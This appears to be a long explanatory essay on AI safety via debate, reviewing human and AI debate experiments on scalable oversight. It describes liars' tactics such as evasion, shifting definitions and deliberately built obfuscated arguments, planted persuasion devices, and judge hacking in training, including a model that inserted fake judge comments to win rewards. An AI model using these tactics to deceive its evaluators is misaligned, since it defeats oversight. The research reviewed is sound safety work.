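An earlier exercise shows that sincere critics can also be badly wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review its intelligence on the Soviet Union. Most of the panel already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency's analysts did. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that this might mean they had done so secretly, though there may have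 been no deployment to find.

### When a second advocate helps

A second advocate is most useful to a judge who has already started to lean one way, or who wouldn't think to ask why someone is keeping quiet. But the advocate needs to know roughly what to look for. If only one side knows what it is hiding, Block's results suggest that a judge who asks her own questions will do better than one who relies on opposing advocates. Besides preventing unfairness, rules that make the heater company hand over its test results give the family's lawyer the knowledge she needs to help the judge.

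An advocate also needs the means to search for evidence. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay for evidence that everyone can see. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more, so a small disadvantage grows. People in the laboratory behaved much as the model predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. Demougin and Deffains (2008) conclude in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that adversarial trials always achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state controls what it spends on investigation, while an adversarial search depends on what each party can afford.

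Judges also need some way to check what advocates say about each other. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi consider a lawyer who questions an opponent to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something. Without safeguards, this makes decisions worse in their model. An honest witness may have no way to prove that he isn't hiding anything. Witnesses' memories also need protection. Recording their first account before either side's lawyer talks to them would give judges something to compare with their later testimony.

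Some questions don't suit two opposed advocates, even if both are honest and well funded. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) gives the example of a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which paintings. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so each choice changes the value of the others. Neither lawyer can argue for one painting without knowing where the rest will go. When the judge raised this problem, a lawyer for one museum said the two were good friends and would work it out.

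## What happened when people stood in for AI debaters?

The question in the tavern experiment had no known answer, so there was no way to measure how often the judges were right, which AI researchers wanted to know. AI systems couldn't yet argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed measuring it with debates between two people, one of them lying, about questions with known answers.

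Irving and Askell were most uncertain about the judge. Debate might let a careful person reach answers she couldn't have worked out alone, because she only has to follow the arguments. But a prejudiced judge might reward whichever debater plays to her prejudice, and training would then produce AI systems that are very good at exploiting prejudice. They suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, and they didn't know which side of the threshold people are on. Experiments with people can test this, but only if the dishonest debaters lie well. If they lie badly, the honest debaters will win for a reason that may not apply to trained AI systems.

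### The first trials

In the OpenAI game with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, players could draw rectangles to show the judge where things were. In one example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest player outlines a floppy ear, and the liar outlines part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that part of the head should then be next to it, where there are only bricks. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answers that there would then be an edge at a certain spot, but that spot is all one colour. The liar resigns because the dispute is now about an area so small that a single pixel might settle it.

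Irving and Askell were wary of drawing strong conclusions from the honest players' wins. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A liar would have to invent consistent details quickly instead of describing what they see. This would catch many human liars, but perhaps not an AI system.

They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One question was whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is probably equal to BPP, the class it can solve quickly with a small chance of error by using random numbers. A layperson was present but hardly took part, because the researchers planned to show the transcript to other laypeople and didn't want the liar's manner to give anything away. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater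 never found out about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

In another debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can tell whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar described a fast method that kept taking a little "amplitude" from one state and adding the same amount to another. The probability of a state is the square of its amplitude, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The honest debater established this with a permitted sentence from Wikipedia, then pointed out that the liar's method broke the rule. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares that add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from one to the other gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98.

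A judge can check that sum without understanding quantum computers, and everyone who judged this debate identified the honest debater. But it was a single debate among OpenAI staff, on a question with no proven answer. The two debates mainly suggest that judges should be able to ask questions because, as in moot court, a question shows the speaker what the judge hasn't understood.

### New rules for new tricks

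In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what a team at OpenAI did next, in the second half of 2019. At first, debaters exchanged short messages and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers looked for a rule to stop it.

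Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs the same as the ice. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a different question to gain control of the debate.

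Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list the liars' main tactics and the rules that the team devised against them:

| Tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evasion: dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and each new round is about one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. |
| Misleading implication: making claims that are all true but together suggest something false | Debaters may also dispute which answer the claims, taken together, support. |
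| Shifting definitions: changing what a word means depending on which claim is under attack | Opponents may cross-examine a saved copy of the debater. |
| Looping: raising the same question again and again so the debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle | Choosing the next claim to debate costs a debater part of the score. |

The researchers also had to deal with overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. They therefore used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With base-2 logarithms, the liar gains about 0.03 points on the honest debater in each of those 98 cases but loses about 7.6 in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores better overall.

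### Questioning a saved copy

Breaking the debate into small claims made shifting definitions a bigger problem, because a debater had only 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar idea. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

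An example about prime numbers shows how cross-examination helps. A liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Under challenge, he has to claim that five of them are no bigger than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). He might say that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, his total adds up, but the claim of two is false because 7 is the only prime in that range.

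The liar can say that "between" excludes 5 if the honest debater attacks the addition, and that it includes 5 if she attacks the count. To prevent this, the rules require saving a copy of each debater at each statement. The honest debater can later ask the liar's copy what "between" meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument she plans to attack. If it says that 5 is excluded, she attacks the count. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction.

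This is harder to evade than cross-examination in court, where a witness has heard the earlier questions and can often guess the lawyer's aim. In the theory of ideal debaters, it also expands the set of problems a weak judge can settle from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers devised two substitutes. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could return to the point where the disputed word first appeared and continue from there with the meaning fixed. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer the question. Going back relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep restarting it. A teammate may misunderstand an honest statement. The researchers thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but published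 no figures for how much it improved accuracy.

### Obfuscated arguments

Dishonest debaters could still win under these rules. In one physics debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

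Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. They also worked out how to build one deliberately. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. He picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

One of these assertions must be false. If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which assertion to attack. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true. That makes four assertions, only one of which is false. After ten rounds there would be 1,024, and an opponent who challenged one at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false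 one.

In the original proposal's example of counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range had the wrong count. The theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find such a mistake. Without that ability, the honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A competitive debate judge wouldn't record that on her flow as an answer to any particular claim.

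Judges can't solve the problem by believing everyone who says this, because a liar can make the same complaint about a sound argument. They also can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. The researchers wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 points when it was less than half finished. A judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure to decide some of those points correctly.

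Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so they may have overestimated how often such arguments would work. A reader suggested the honest debater should say that the whole argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but pointed out that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to explain to a layperson. Later researchers have designed protocols to avoid the problem.

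### When arguments added nothing

A group at New York University then tested debate on questions about fiction instead of physics, where the evidence is in the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

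The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds with the full story. With the story alone, they chose the right answer about 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. When they also had the quotations, they were right 72% to 74% of the time. Adding the arguments lowered their accuracy slightly, to between 68% and 72%. Judges were a little more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

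The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, published later the same year, added a round in which writers attacked the original arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people who took part in a trial, and they had up to five minutes per decision. Judges who saw only the quotations and the story chose the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 73% when judges also saw the arguments and 72% when they saw the replies too. Some of the remaining answers were abstentions. The differences weren't significant.

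One likely reason is that judges could look at the story themselves. The quotations showed them where to look, and once a judge has found a passage, a partisan's account of it may add little. Judges also couldn't ask questions, and writers didn't have to defend their arguments against repeated attack, so they could get away with claims that further questioning would have discredited. In a survey after the first experiment, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

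### Debaters and hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment at the university, run by a team that included two of the same researchers. This time the team hid the story from the judge and let the debate continue for as long as she wanted. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

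The questions came from the same collection as before. The researchers kept only those that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone had got right with unlimited time. They also left out any that a sentence or two could settle. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the website highlighted to show the judge it was genuine. The judge saw the two speeches together, so she couldn't identify the liar by who took longer to write.

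After each round, the judge could ask questions and had to say how likely each answer was to be right. Her final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Suppose she continues twice and stops when she is 80% sure of one answer. If it is correct, she scores log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. If it is wrong, she gave the correct answer only 20% and scores about −2.42. Like the cash prize in the tournament study of debaters' beliefs, this score rewards people for reporting what they really think. Debaters scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length.

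The researchers compared these debates with consultancies. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read per round in both formats.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

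Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. They had to appear helpful while leaving out the damaging evidence, because the judge knew which answer they were defending and would have taken silence as a sign that it was wrong.

The researchers illustrated this with a question about a spy story. A Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own plans. At first the judge was 70% confident that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended up 99% sure that Pashkov was framing the Cubans.

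In the consultancy, a different session on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer. He repeatedly quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". He also quoted the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice, but not what Pashkov does with it later. The judge asked directly for evidence for the other side and suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still chose the wrong answer. This fits Block's finding, from experiments on legal procedure, that an opponent helps most when she has some idea what the other side is hiding, since the honest debater in the debate had read the whole story.

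### Why judges went wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and noted what caused the mistake. The table shows each cause that contributed to at least a tenth of the mistakes in either debates or consultancies. A mistake could have several causes.

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
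| The honest side didn't use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
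| The question itself was faulty | 4% | 13% |

Michael and colleagues think many of the mistakes in debates would be easy to prevent. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing her mind, so nobody could answer her final reasoning. Requiring one more round would fix that. More skilful debaters would also use the evidence better, whereas a more skilful consultant would hide it better. But each column covers only about 25 mistakes, and practice would improve the dishonest debaters too.

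Judges also differed a lot. The best two, both members of the research team, got all 36 of their debates right. But even when judges said they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time, and the scoring rule penalizes such confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is slightly worse than the average score in debates (−0.89) but better than the average in consultancies (−1.24).

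### Comparing people with GPT-4

The researchers also ran sessions in which OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest AI models, replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

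When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges were right more often in debates (84% instead of 78%) and less often in consultancies (74% instead of 80%). Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers take the results as a sign that debate will become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing. They may be right, but people also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than skill, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest. The results date from 2023 and are poor evidence of how current AI systems would debate.

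### How far the result goes

The sessions weren't fully randomised. The team began collecting debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy format in June and added GPT-4 in July, and some participants joined or left in between. The consultancies may therefore have had different judges, or the same judges with more practice. After the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference between debate and consultancy was still just significant (p = 0.049). But they also held several sessions on the same story, and sometimes on the same question, so the results weren't fully independent.

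A later study found a similar pattern. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, but stayed roughly the same with consultancy, going from 51% to 49%. Since the debate group started lower, some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean.

The researchers chose the consultancy baseline to represent the worst case, an expert who is trying to deceive, so they forced the consultant to be wrong half the time. A real AI adviser trained in the usual way might be right much more often, so the 74% for consultancy is also not an estimate of how often people would be right if they relied on one.

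Short stories are a favourable subject for debate. Judges had no strong opinions about the characters beforehand, and the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the text. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments a significant problem. This may be because an honest debater can usually find the passage in the story that refutes a false claim, which Barnes couldn't do with the water pipes.

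The researchers also could not easily tell whether the dishonest debaters lied as well as possible. They could see when an honest debater had missed a useful passage, because it was in the story. To show that a liar had missed a better lie, they would have had to invent the lie themselves and guess whether the judge would have believed it. An AI system could practise on far more debates than these students did, and might find strategies they never thought of.

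## How well do judges do when the debaters are AI systems?

The sessions with GPT-4 in 2023 showed no clear benefit from giving it an opponent, but later models have done better. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had stronger models debate stories the judges couldn't read, and human judges chose the right answer up to 88% of the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't reliably beat asking the judge without a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training AI systems to win debates could make judges more accurate.

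### Judges with opinions

Judges are more likely to have strong feelings about COVID-19 than about characters in a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream scientific views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which may sound wrong to someone who strongly supports masks.

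OpenAI's GPT-4o argued in all 896 sessions, half of them debates and half consultancies. It could cite sources, and the judge could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

The consultant often changed judges' minds, whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. Judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, and judges who started out right abandoned the correct answer 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Adding an opponent helped mostly by keeping judges who were already right from being misled. Among judges with mainstream views, 9% of debates moved the judge from the right answer to the wrong one, compared with 23% of consultancies.

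Rahman and colleagues also checked the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by saying "50%" every time.

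Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Both groups improved by 7 points after debates. The advantage was smaller for sceptics because they did better with consultants than people with mainstream views did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues, used subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic airliners. In one example, the false statement was that the US government spent the 1970s funding research into supersonic airliners, and the true one was that it had banned supersonic passenger flights. Someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably guess the false one. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued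 for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

In the experiment, 507 people each judged only one question. Debate improved judges' accuracy and consultancy didn't. The percentages for debate fit a group of about 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. That is a real improvement, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The debate group finished at 58% and the consultancy group at 49%, and groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

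### Voting and discussion

Some participants discussed the debate with other people, or with two AI models, before giving a final answer. Carro and colleagues also simulated votes by small groups, combining answers that people had already given separately and either counting them equally or weighting them by confidence.

| How people decided | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
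|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Alone, on a related question the debate hadn't covered | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

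Only the improvement for people judging alone on the question debated and the two improvements for voting are statistically significant. Discussion added almost nothing to what people had gained from the debate.

Weighted voting produced the best score, but the size of its improvement is a little misleading because a majority vote exaggerates the average voter's tendency to be right or wrong. If three people decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. The average participant was slightly worse than a coin toss before the debates, so voting lowered the starting score as well as raising the final one. The people whose answers went into the votes were right about 61% of the time on their own, so weighting and combining their answers added roughly four points.

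Weighting judgments by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right, and to some extent they were. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

### Planted rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could win votes with style. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models debate who did it, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to include one of four devices:

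- anchoring, which uses early information to colour how the judge takes in the rest;
- verbosity, which makes the case longer;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon, which makes the case sound expert without adding any reasoning.

The device appeared on the side that was right in half the rewritten debates and on the side that was wrong in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was, and those who got it right received a small bonus.

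On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates could expect to win about 59% if it alone used a device. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which of the four worked.

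The debates were also an unrepresentative sample of AI rhetoric. Six AI models judged every draft, and Liu and colleagues regenerated each manipulated debate until at least one model switched towards the side with the device and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of casually added jargon. But a debater trained against human judges would search much more thoroughly for ways to persuade them, and might find something stronger.

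People who correctly identified which side had used a device were less likely to vote for that side (48%, compared with 63% of everyone else). Similarly, jurors in the mock trial turned against a driver after the prosecutor accused him of manipulating them. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more likely to see tricks in an argument they have already rejected.

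Judges also did better when the honest side spoke first (63% right, against 41% when it spoke second). This result is hard to interpret because there were only four stories and the speaking order was fixed within each one. The honest side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it went first.

Carro's result and Liu's can both be right, because they measure different things. Carro compared what people thought before and after a debate. Liu compared debates in which different sides had the device, and had no measure of what people would have thought without a debate. Suppose a device worth 8.6 points turned up in Carro's debates, where accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. If only the dishonest debater used it, accuracy would end at about 49%, and if only the honest one did, at about 66%. Either way the judges would finish better off than they started. (The two experiments used different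 tasks, so this is only an illustration.)

If both debaters used equally effective devices, the effects should roughly cancel out. The main danger for AI debate is a device that works better for a false answer than for a true one, as an obfuscated argument would. Liu's main analysis pooled honest and dishonest uses, so it doesn't show whether any of these four devices works better for false answers.

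### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to do most of the judging. Carro's team gave the same debates to several models, and the results varied widely. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would score.

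One likely reason, judging by the starting scores, is that the larger models had already learned most of these facts in training, so they learned little from the debate. In Khan's experiments, by contrast, the AI judges couldn't have known what happened in the hidden story, so a debater who quoted it gave them new information.

The researchers also tried to give the AI judges beliefs by instructing them to hold a true or false general view of each subject. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved the judges further toward the view they were told to hold. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among those given the false view and rose from 91% to 93% among those given the true one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy among judges given the false view rose from 4% to 20%. These results may reflect obedience more than belief, because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and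 to revise it if they heard good enough reasons.

On panels of AI judges, as on juries, members in the minority sometimes switched to the majority's view. When seven copies of Claude discussed a case, minority judges who were right switched more often than those who were wrong (17% against 9%). On panels of different models playing people of different backgrounds, those who were wrong switched more often (28% against 11%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. It isn't clear whether the different models or the different personas were responsible.

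Panels were less accurate when they had to agree than when they voted. In panels of three Claude copies, two of which had been given the true view, accuracy was 93% with voting and 82% with required consensus. This is discouraging for attempts to make a weak judge reliable by running more copies of it, since the copies share their mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Oddly, playing a person whose views may be mistaken helped the model find the truth, and nobody has explained why. In Carro's experiment, AI judges with assigned views were much closer to human accuracy.

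### Arguing what the AI seems to believe

All these debaters argued assigned positions, and nobody checked which answers they would have given without an assignment. This matters because AI debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. An AI system that takes its assigned false answer to be true isn't lying, and may argue for it as well as an honest debater would.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore began by asking four models for their own views on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and dropped it if any model's answer changed with the wording. This left 145 of 300 questions. The models then debated each other on both sides of every remaining question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

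All four models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they seemed to hold. But in blind comparisons of individual arguments, GPT-5 usually preferred those a model had made against its apparent position. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that Haiku also had opinions. It picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued or in what order. AI models learn from similar data, so a debater defending its own opinion was probably often defending Haiku's too. It could win more debates that way without arguing better. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether debaters' beliefs help a judge find the truth.

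When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the judge's side if they were told that the judge's outlook conflicted with their own view. They rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. A human debater who has read a judge's published philosophy also adapts her arguments to the judge, but she can't change her side.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

In an "open" consultancy, the AI chooses its own answer and argues for it. In the form of open debate that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Consultancy is much harder for debate to outperform when the consultant can choose. If an AI system is right 70% of the time, a judge who always believes an open consultant is also right 70% of the time, compared with half the time when the consultant's answer is assigned.

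*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open versions of both methods. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. In debates, a critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

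A judge who approves everything will score high on accuracy when most solutions are correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models they tested and made no clear difference in the other two. The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

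In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. A bad critic can therefore do harm beyond raising bad objections, because it can lead the judge to check less. With only five pairs, though, many differences between models could explain the split. The team later added mathematics, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

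A commenter on the same post also suggests that a critic from the same family of models as the judge may miss the same errors. These critics were also free to agree, which makes them more like a second opinion than an opposing advocate. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training against a judge

The AI systems in these experiments have not been trained against their judges. A system trained that way may face the same judge many thousands of times, and each win makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. Training can therefore lead to judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

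Even small models can learn to fool an AI judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rewarded small models when an AI judge accepted their solutions to school arithmetic problems. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less, but training against them still didn't clearly make the models more accurate on new problems.

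A critic would only have had to point to that last sum. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a critic during training solves the problem. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on an AI judge's ratings. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They withheld the correct answers from the judge and used them to check whether the model's answers were actually right.

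In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the remaining share, here 0.25.

Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge to its solutions. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

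With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Avoiding the later decline probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

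This training worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favor long arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. That kept the contest balanced, but a subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. They think training by debate leads by default to judge hacking, where players win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, unless developers restrict the players.

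The critic's instructions made little difference. Kenton and colleagues told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But like the trial lawyers Frankel complained about, the critic was rewarded for winning. It got a higher reward whenever the solution lost, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. Rewarding a model for winning could also favour honesty. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, training soon overrode that instruction too, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

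Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to beat the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's model could already solve most of the easier problems, and that Wells's team had to cut its reasoning short to handicap it. Kenton's team also used more capable models. But their critic behaved in much the same way until they limited the length of its output, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

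Critics go wrong more easily than solvers, possibly because a critic who doesn't invent objections can win only when the solver makes a mistake, which happens less often as the solver improves. A solver, by contrast, can usually do better by getting more answers right.

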